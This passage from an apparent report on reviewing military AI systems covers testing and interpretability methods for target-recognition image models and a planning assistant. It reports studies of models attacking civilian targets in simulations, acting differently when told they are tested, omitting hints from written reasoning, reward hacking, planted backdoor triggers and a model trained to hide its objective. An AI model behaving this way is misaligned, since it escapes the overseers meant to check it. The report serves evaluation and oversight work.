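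The percentages deserve less weight. Half the options offered to the models were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. A simulation allows up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes is little more than 1 per cent of that maximum. Choices within a simulation influence one another, so each model has only 30 independent trials. Gemini-2.5's 5 bad simulations out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 35 per cent. All three models are also old by now.

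Knowing the rules does not seem to prevent a model from choosing to attack civilian targets. GPT-4o scored above 93 per cent in most categories of *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions about military legal and ethical rules, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two tests differ in many ways, but a reviewer should not accept a high score on legal questions as evidence that a model's proposals will be lawful.

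*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to planning work. The researchers turned conflicts since 1945 into 136 anonymised scenarios, asked nine models for a course of action in each, and measured how often the recommendations respected the legal constraints. Scores ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. When the researchers compressed the small model further to make it faster, its score fell to 7.5 per cent. Models that have to run on limited hardware are routinely compressed in this way, so a reviewer needs results for the compressed version that will be installed.

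The researchers also removed or falsified some of the information. On a separate scale for decision quality, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 when 40 per cent of it was missing, and only 0.48 when the same share was contradictory. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict between reports. This may be the study's most useful result for case B, because intelligence reports often contradict one another and a fluent summary could hide the disagreement from the staff.

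The scoring is a weak point. Military law experts wrote the checklists, but three of the nine language models being tested applied them. The researchers report that the models' scoring agreed strongly with that of human experts on a sample of 27 scenarios. The models date from early 2026, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current models.

Newer models do better on many tests, but a model with a high average score can still be inconsistent. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions came in groups of four close variants, such as counting similar objects in different pictures. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same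 five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, was right on 95.6 per cent of single tries but fully consistent on only 80.5 per cent of the groups.

An intelligence staff that runs the assistant hundreds of times a day will notice the second kind of figure more than the first. Repeating a question is not a reliable check, because about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Rewording it may work better, since a model that fails one variant usually gets the others right. The study deliberately used questions that some model had already failed, and none of them concerned war. People are not perfectly consistent either. Individual volunteers got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, so the study is no evidence that a tired analyst would do better than the best models.

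Some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If they behave better when they do, they will fail less often in trials than in use. More trials would not correct this, because they would only measure behaviour under test more precisely. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a war in 32 scenarios. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's average fell. The experiment shows that a model's answers about the use of force can depend heavily on being told it is being tested, but not that models would notice a test they weren't told about.

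The best remedy for case B is to make the trials hard to distinguish from ordinary work. The staff could run the assistant on real incoming reports for some months without acting on its proposals, while analysts do the same work independently. This would also remove much of the distribution shift, at least until a new war brings different reports. Testers should count related reports as a group, as they would lorries at one site. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the correction for this grouping in language-model tests.

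### How far testing answers the review questions

Testing works best on the question about sensors, one of the eight in the weapons review. Testers can vary distance, light and haze, and physics helps them judge how sensors will perform at values between those tested. Testing is also good at showing what an update changes, because testers can try the old and new versions on exactly the same lorries or reports. It will miss a change that affects only cases outside the trials, but it can show whether any measured limit has been crossed.

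Testing gives partial answers on error rates, malfunctions, deception and warnings. A measured error rate is well founded only where the trials resemble the circumstances of use, and someone has to argue for that resemblance from evidence other than the trials. Engineers can cut the data link or dirty the lens to see how the system responds, but they will not think of every fault. A team that plays the enemy can report which decoys fooled the system, but it cannot tell which ones a real enemy will invent. Testers can count how often the system failed without giving a warning, but only for failures that occurred in the trials.

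Testing can only partly answer the question of what triggers the target profile, because testers can check only the cues they already suspect. Ordinary testing cannot answer the question about tampering at all. Even 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about a planted flaw that none of them sets off, so the reviewer has to look for it in the records of the data and weights, or inside the model.

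## Interpretability of the image models that recognise targets

Researchers can search an image model in several ways for cues that testers did not suspect. These methods nearly always produce an image or other output to inspect, but it is harder to establish whether that output is true of the model and how often a search misses an important cue.

### How much a network can learn from the background

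A munition that recognises prepared earth instead of radars is an invented example, but real recognition methods have had the same kind of problem. MSTAR is a public collection of images of ten types of military vehicle, made with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes. In 2004 and 2005 researchers showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the ground around the vehicles.

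*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) repeated the check with a modern network and a newer image collection, ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything outside the vehicle's immediate area blanked out. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

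| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The 73.3 per cent shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information, because a different network produced the figure. The results for new scenes are better evidence that it does. In those scenes, the network trained on whole images did 8 points worse than the one trained only on vehicles, so what it had learned about backgrounds was misleading it.

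Training on more radar images did not help. Shaya also tested a model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the first network. The two did about equally well on whole images in familiar scenes, so a reviewer who saw only the usual accuracy figure would not have noticed the difference.

The angle from which an image is taken may also act as a false cue. In another of Shaya's experiments, the training set included images from the test angle for 30 vehicle types but not for 10 others. When the other training images came from an angle 45 degrees away, the network recognised those 10 types only 9 per cent of the time and labelled nearly 90 per cent of their images as one of the other 30. It seems to have learned that an image from the test angle must show one of those 30. A munition with this fault might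 confidently identify a lorry as a radar vehicle because of the direction from which the munition was diving.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the network's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

Eᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Here x is the image, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, S(x) is the network's score for "radar vehicle", and Eᵢ(x) is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. If Eᵢ is 0.2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. Developers use the same calculus in training, where they vary the weights instead of the pixels. Software calculates Eᵢ for every pixel at once and displays the large values as bright spots on a copy of the image.

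The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the score is already close to its maximum, no single pixel will move it much, and the antenna may look unimportant even if the network depends on it. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the real one. Grad-CAM, another common method, applies gradients to the network's late internal layers and produces a smoother, coarser heat map.

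All these maps show which parts of an image the network uses as evidence, but not what it detects there. A bright patch over the antenna could mean that the network responds to the antenna's shape, to its shadow or to a shade of paint. A map would also be a poor way to discover the viewing-angle fault, because the angle affects the whole image.

### Whether a map is true of the model

A saliency map can look convincing but depend little on the network it is meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture throughout. Its maps resembled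 the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

In the maps from integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An analyst judging by eye could have mistaken those maps for real explanations.

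Later work cast doubt on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the checks to models that locate objects as well as name them, which are closer to the model in case A. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map can still misrepresent how the network uses them.

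A more direct check is to remove the parts of an image that a map marks as important and see whether the score falls. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) does this with images divided into 196 patches. The researchers blank out the patches one at a time, starting with the most important, then do the same starting with the least important. A larger gap between the two results means a better map. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the paper's new method scored 0.38, compared with 0.37 for the best older method and 0.27 for the worst.

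Such scores depend on the tester's choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one. Blanking out a patch makes the image unfamiliar to the model, so the class score may fall for that reason rather than because the patch mattered. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a map's ranking holds under several kinds of replacement.

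Work on radar images shows how easily testers can judge an explanation method by the wrong standard. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM and similar methods produce blurred heatmaps on images from a Chinese radar satellite and have difficulty covering the whole target, and it presents a new method whose heatmaps fit the target closely. But if a network relies on the ground beside a vehicle, an accurate heatmap should highlight the ground. A method that always highlights the vehicle would hide the fault a reviewer most needs to find.

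### Concept tests and altered images

A concept test checks whether a concept that a person can name influences the model's score. To find out whether the model in case A relies on prepared earth, an analyst collects images with and without prepared earth and records the network's internal activity for each. The analyst then finds the direction in that activity that best separates the two groups, and calculates whether a small step in this direction raises the score for "radar vehicle". If it does for most radar images, prepared earth probably influences the score. The best-known version is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors).

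The answer is in words a reviewer can use, which is an advantage over a heat map, but someone has to think of testing for prepared earth first.

Analysts can test a network from the outside with counterfactual images, changing only one thing in an image and comparing the scores. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates one version of this, in which software cuts out the object, fills the hole in the background and combines objects with backgrounds at random. The paper uses the new images to train networks to ignore the background, but testers could also use them for an audit, for example by placing the same radar on earth, tarmac and snow thousands of times. They would still need some real trials, because the network might react to the edges of the cut-out.

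### Whether people can find a planted cue

Researchers test these methods by planting a false cue in a network and checking whether anyone can find it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it choose the linked class more than 85 per cent of the time.

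They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the flawed model:

| Explanation shown | Not warned about false cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
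| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and the concept test tended to reject the flawed model. Saliency maps also caused false alarms, often highlighting the hospital tag in networks that did not rely on it, perhaps because a tag has sharp edges. The methods worked very poorly on the blurred background, the planted cue most like dust or haze.

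*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued more hopefully that some methods may detect false cues that nobody has named in advance. But in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues found another weakness. They planted 12 faults in a network, each with its own trigger. One made the network label almost any image containing a smiley-face sticker as a bullfrog. When given images that already contained the sticker-like triggers, 16 saliency methods often located them no better than an edge detector did.

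Methods that generate images from scratch did better in that study. They search for a pattern that pushes the network towards a chosen answer, so they do not need a picture of the trigger. This is the most relevant result of the older work for a weapons review, because a reviewer who suspects tampering will not have a picture of the enemy's painted mark. The researchers still saw much room for improvement.

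A demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives better figures for an easier problem. In it, a network is trained to associate a white square in the corner of an image with cars. When the square was present, the brightest point fell on it in 96 per cent of gradient maps and 100 per cent of Grad-CAM maps. When the square was absent, the brightest point still fell on that corner in 56 and 92 per cent of maps, respectively. In those cases, an analyst would see a highlighted corner with nothing in it and would have to work out what the network had learned to detect there.

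The newer studies have improved the tools and the scoring more than they have changed the basic finding. People can usually confirm a visible cue they already suspect. There is much less evidence that they can find one they do not suspect, or do it in military images.

### Sparse autoencoders

A newer approach tries to list everything a network has learned to notice. Reading the network's units one by one does not work well, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as antennas, tree branches and fence posts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these mixtures into individual features. It takes the internal activity at one layer and rewrites it as a long list of numbers, most of them close to zero:

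z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = mean of (x̂ − x)² + λ · mean of |z|

In these formulas, x is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity for one patch of the image, not the image itself. The list z holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those features. The autoencoder learns the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. An analyst then names each feature after looking at the image patches that activate it most strongly.

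Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The autoencoder turned the network's 768 numbers for each image patch into 8,192 features. Some features responded mainly to landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, though none responded exclusively to one part. For example, one landing-gear feature also responded to engines.

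To test whether the features mattered, he chose eight and blurred the area around the patch where each was strongest. This changed the network's answer 22 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent when he blurred a random area of the same size. But when he switched off the feature itself throughout the image, the answer never changed. The features identified parts of the image that mattered, but the network used many features at once to reach its answer.

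This approach is attractive for case A because nobody has to suspect beforehand that the detector relies on the ground. A feature for prepared earth would appear as a row of patches showing bare soil, and an analyst could ask why a radar detector needs it. Sharma's study cannot show whether this would work, because he cropped the photographs closely around the aircraft, which removed most of the background.

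The list may also be incomplete. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four autoencoder designs to recover them. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71 per cent of its variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. They found mainly the most common ones. This is a serious weakness for a weapons review, since an enemy's planted mark would be rare in the training images.

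In the same study, autoencoders for language models scored 0.90 on a standard measure of how interpretable their features are. Versions whose main directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what the network uses.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in vision models. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, most common quality measures were only weakly or moderately related, and the two designed to capture interpretability did not agree with each other. In the paper's own measure, a language model describes each feature and then predicts where it will be active. In a small survey, its results had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, but with so few images the true value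 could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

Language models have also made it practical to check far more features than a person could. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a related method to split part of a vision model into 4,096 components. A language model rates how closely each relates to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers switch off those with high ratings. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model examines features from chest X-rays for a network meant to detect a collapsed lung. Every collapsed lung in the training data appears with a chest drain, so the network could learn to detect the drain instead. But the language model's instructions name drains as a false cue. An auditor of case A would need instructions that work without naming prepared earth.

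### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model in case A relies on the background instead of the vehicle. An audit with the methods above catches this fault 60 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of sound models. The audit finds nothing. The chance of that result is:

faulty model, fault missed: 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

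sound model, no false alarm: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The chance that the model is faulty despite passing the audit is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), or 10 per cent. The audit has halved the risk, but one such model in ten would still be aiming at the ground. If the audit had raised an alarm, the chance of a fault would have risen to 60 per cent, enough to justify new trials but not to reject the model.

How much a clean result lowers the risk of a fault depends heavily on the audit's catch rate. If the audit catches only 20 per cent of faults, a clean result lowers the risk from 20 to about 18 per cent. If it catches 95 per cent, the risk falls to about 1.4 per cent. A reviewer who does not know the catch rate cannot tell these cases apart, so an audit without known error rates cannot support a numerical estimate of the risk. Such an audit can still find faults, but a reviewer can conclude very little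 from a clean result.

Developers could measure the audit's error rates by running it on networks with planted faults and on sound ones, without telling the auditors which is which. If the auditors caught 30 faults out of 50, the true catch rate would probably be between 45 and 74 per cent, and the risk after a clean audit between about 7 and 13 per cent. Even this range may be too optimistic, because planted cues tend to be stronger than those a network picks up by accident. The starting figure of 20 per cent is also a judgement, and Shaya's results suggest it could be too low for a model whose training images came from only a few places.

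### What the methods could add to a weapons review

An audit helps a reviewer most by suggesting what to test in a trial. If several maps highlight the ground, or a feature responds to bare soil, testers know to vary the ground under radars and lorries and measure the error rate. An explanation should appear on the commander's page of limits only if a trial has confirmed it. It can then be written as a plain warning, such as "may strike any large vehicle parked on levelled ground".

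An audit can also support the claim that test results will hold somewhere new. If separate methods and altered images all indicate that the model responds to the antenna, the reviewer has a reason, though not proof, to expect the scores to carry over. To check for tampering, the reviewer can use methods that generate trigger patterns to search for a mark that appears in none of the trials, which is worth doing even if the search is unreliable.

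Shaya's comparison would be a sensible minimum. It takes two extra training runs, one on images with the vehicles removed and one on images with only the vehicles. Any developer with the training images can do it. A reviewer could ask for both results beside every accuracy figure.

Published work on military imagery is scarce, and most of it uses radar images. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on target recognition in thermal infrared, attributes the lack of large labelled collections to confidentiality. Much of the infrared work is civilian, such as *Benchmarking Vision Transformers and CNNs for Thermal Photovoltaic Fault Detection* (2025), which makes saliency maps for images of solar panels. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) tested models that answer questions about infrared images and found that many of their correct answers were not based on heat. Some of the explanations cited headlight reflections,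 which belong to visible light. Armed forces may have better secret studies, but a reviewer cannot assume so. The error rates of an audit on photographs of dogs may not apply to a drone's camera feed.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Developers can build a network whose reasoning people can read, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network detects things that people can name, and a simple formula combines them into an answer. For case A, the detectors might look for an antenna, a mast, a cargo bed and a crane, and the formula might add points for an antenna and subtract them for a crane. A reviewer could read the formula much as they would read the firing rule of a ship's gun.

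Such a model can still learn the wrong thing, but the mistake is easier to see. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses Waterbirds, a collection of images in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. "Beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" were among one model's five main reasons for classifying something as a water bird. That model was right 63.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 25.8 per cent for the worst combination of bird and background.

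Six people marked the concepts they considered false cues. Simply deleting those concepts lowered worst-case accuracy to 13.9 per cent, because the model had learned too little about the birds themselves. Ordinary retraining introduced new background concepts, including "water" and "bamboo". When the researchers also changed the training data to break the link between bird and background, worst-case accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent and average accuracy to 73.6 per cent. So a readable model helps people find a fault, but they may still need different data to correct it.

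How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on its design and the task. On Waterbirds, a different readable model, which compares parts of an image with typical patches from the training photographs, averaged 92.3 per cent before any correction. On another collection the order was reversed, and the patch-based model scored 80.9 per cent against 92.9 for the one based on named concepts. For radar images, *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) reports accurate recognition with a transparent reasoning process, and criticises earlier methods for making only the inputs readable.

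Shaya's figures show the effect of a simpler restriction, letting the network see only the vehicle. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on MSTAR and by 3.5 points in the familiar scenes of ATRNet-STAR, but rose by 8 points in new scenes. Accuracy that depends on the background is of little use to a force that has to fight somewhere else, so a reviewer should compare designs on unfamiliar ground before deciding that the readable one loses too much accuracy.

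Readable models are most promising where a few visible parts define the target and the camera gets close enough to show them. At long range, when a vehicle is only a few pixels across, the image may not show its antenna. Developers could then add a rule from older munitions that allows a strike only if a second sensor also detects the right radio signal. That rule is easy to read and test, but it would prevent attacks on radars that are switched off, and the image model was used to make those attacks possible.

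## Interpretability of language models used in planning and target selection

Suppose the assistant in case B puts a disused dairy on a list of proposed targets and describes it as a drone workshop. Its justification cites an intercepted phone call and a report of lorries arriving at night. The justification does not mention that another officer's request that morning said "we think they are working out of the old dairy". A staff officer who asks why the building is on the list could be asking which documents the assistant received, what reasons it states, or what computation produced the proposal.

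Unlike an image model, which outputs only a score, a language model can give reasons for anything it proposes. Researchers therefore have to check whether those reasons are the ones that produced the proposal, and look for any that are missing from the explanation.

### Reading the written reasoning

Most current language models can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A team can store this text and have a person or a second language model search it for warning signs, such as a claim that no report supports. This method takes fewer resources than the others because it needs no access to the model's weights. But some suppliers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a ministry that wants the full text should ask for it in the contract.

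In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. Where the hint made the model switch to the suggested option, it appeared in the reasoning in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so an officer should not assume that a long, detailed explanation is complete.

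The remark about the dairy is a hint of this kind. If the 25 per cent rate applied to the assistant, and officers' remarks had changed 100 of its proposals, its reasoning would omit the remark in 75 of them. The true rate for case B could be quite different, because both models are old and a multiple-choice question takes less reasoning than a comparison of 40 intelligence reports. Written reasoning tends to be more informative when the model could not do the task without it.

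But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A staff that upgrades its assistant might therefore get better proposals but less informative reasoning.

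### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity instead of its text. To build one for unsupported claims, an analyst collects several hundred passages with such claims and several hundred without, and runs them all through the model. For each passage, the analyst records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h. Training then finds a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that the formula below gives values near 1 for unsupported claims and near 0 for the rest:

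p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. This takes very little computation compared with running the model, so a probe can check every sentence as the assistant writes it. Most of the effort goes into labelling the examples and getting access to the model's internal activity, which a supplier may not allow.

Probes can be very accurate in tests. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, built one to detect deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in the test scenarios. The researchers still did not think it good enough to be a robust defence.

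Some invented figures for case B show why. Suppose a probe for unsupported claims catches 95 per cent of them, with false alarms on 1 per cent of sound proposals, and 20 of 1,000 proposals contain an unsupported claim:

correct alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19

false alarms: 980 × 0.01 ≈ 10

About two alarms in three are correct, which would make the probe a great help to a busy staff. But intelligence reports are full of rumour, deception and contradiction, and few probes have been trained on text like that. If the false-alarm rate rose to 10 per cent, there would be 98 false alarms and only about one alarm in six would be correct, so the staff would soon start to ignore the alarms.

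A probe also shows only that information is present in the model's activity. The assistant might represent the fact that a claim is unsupported without using that fact in its answer. To test whether the assistant uses it, an analyst can shift the activity along the direction given by w and check whether the answer changes, as in a concept test of an image model.

Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can name, would make better probes. Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A plain probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests it had not been trained on. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features were easier to read and fitted the training data, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Unfamiliar situations are where a military reviewer would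 most want help. The team made this line of research a lower priority.

More recent work goes back to the network's individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected single neurons as detectors of harmful text without using labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A staff might use such a neuron when a new problem appears, before anyone has had time to label examples.

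Companies are also building probes for live use. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at the task. Goodfire says the probes work in real time and at scale. Reward hacking could arise in case B if a developer trained the assistant on officers' approvals, because the assistant might learn to write proposals that officers tend to approve even when the evidence is weak.

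### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps between a prompt and one word of the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

They first trained a "replacement model", which imitates parts of the original with 30 million features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. They removed the minor contributions, grouped related features by hand and named the groups. Because the resulting diagram describes the replacement model, they tested it on the original model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

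One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a more direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin".

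In simplified form, the contribution of one feature to the next step is its own strength multiplied by the strength of the connection. An ideal graph for the dairy might contain these invented values:

officer's remark: 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5

lorries at night: 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.4

intercepted call: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The remark would account for three-quarters of the total of 2.0, and the staff officer would have an answer.

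Something close to this has worked on a much smaller problem. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that included multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had already got the answer 4. The model cannot work out that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the graph, it had divided the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In a control problem that the model could solve, the square root of 64, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

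The researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find when they chose both problems. They gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained analyst could often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one to two hours, but needed more time to confirm it. If the assistant makes 100 proposals a day and each graph takes an hour and a half, the staff would need 150 hours of expert work a day and might learn something useful about 25 of the proposals. Each graph also explains only one word of the output, and a justification has dozens.

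A larger problem for case B is that these graphs do not explain attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it uses. In the cosine example, the graph showed how the model used the suggested answer but not why it used that answer at all. The prompt in case B contains 40 reports and an officer's remark, and much of what the staff officer wants to know is which of these the model used and why.

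*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a later paper, starts on this problem with a method for finding the signals that cause attention to link two words. The method needs only a single run of the model and no replacement model, so it should take much less computation. That would remove two obstacles to using such maps on long prompts, but the paper does not show that anyone could read a map of 40 reports.

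### Translating internal activity into text

The newest approach has a language model describe the activity in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the version that has attracted the most attention. The developers make three copies of a model. They leave the first unchanged and record its activity. They train the second to turn a piece of that activity into a short text, and the third to turn the text back into activity:

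activity h → text → reconstructed activity ĥ

The score improves as ĥ gets closer to h, and training adjusts the second and third copies together to improve it. Nobody has to label examples or guess in advance what the model's output might conceal.

Anthropic used the method to find training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. It also found signs that models recognised they were being tested without writing this down. For case B, an analyst could apply the method at the point just before the assistant names the dairy. A text such as "the user already suspects this building" would give the staff officer a strong lead.

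The text may be false, however. Anthropic found that it sometimes includes invented details, in one case a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. An analyst can catch such errors by comparing the text with the prompt, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's staff therefore look for themes that recur across many texts and try to confirm them by other methods.

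The training does not directly reward truth. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this but found that the texts became more informative during training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction proves only that the text identifies the activity, which it can do while describing it wrongly. Similarly, a letter addressed to "the red house on the corner" may reach the right address even if the house is orange. Šekrst and Geld compare the texts to written reasoning, which people also take as a report on the process it accompanies.

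This objection is right about what the score proves, but the texts can still be useful because an analyst can test their claims by other means, just as testers can follow up a saliency map with a trial. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a sensible middle course by judging each claim in a text separately. But it counts a claim as faithful if the claim is true of the model's activity and grounded in it, which does not show that the model later used that information.

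The translator may also repeat the prompt. A model trained to predict the words near a given point could write "a building used to make drones" because that description appears in a report in the prompt, without revealing anything about the assistant's reasoning. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this repetition an explicit step. Its method first reconstructs the original text from the activity, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the detail than the best earlier method. Analysts can check the reconstruction for errors. It shows them what content the activity carries, but little about why the assistant proposed the dairy.

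An armed force would probably use a model that it had trained further on its own material, while the available translator would have been built for the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this situation with twelve modified models, each trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Translators built for the unmodified models produced the word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions in the text. If positions were independent, an auditor who read ten of them at random would have a 4 to 22 per cent chance of never seeing the word. Neighbouring positions are likely to be related, so the real chance is probably higher. The auditor would also have to recognise the word as significant among many others.

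Computation also limits the method, because the translator writes hundreds of word fragments for each position it reads. If the 40 reports come to 20,000 fragments and each description takes 300, describing every position once would mean writing 6 million fragments for a single request. Anthropic considers the method impractical for reading every position in a long transcript, so an analyst has to choose a few and may choose the wrong ones.

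A related method, the Jacobian lens, needs less computation. It uses a single matrix multiplication to turn activity at a given layer into a list of related words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. If "dairy" appeared near the top of the list before the assistant had reached the reports, that would be suspicious, but the analyst would have to work out what it meant.

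### Searching for a hidden objective

The methods so far explain one answer at a time. A reviewer may also want to know whether the model has a general tendency that its developers did not intend, including one that an enemy planted.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a language model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

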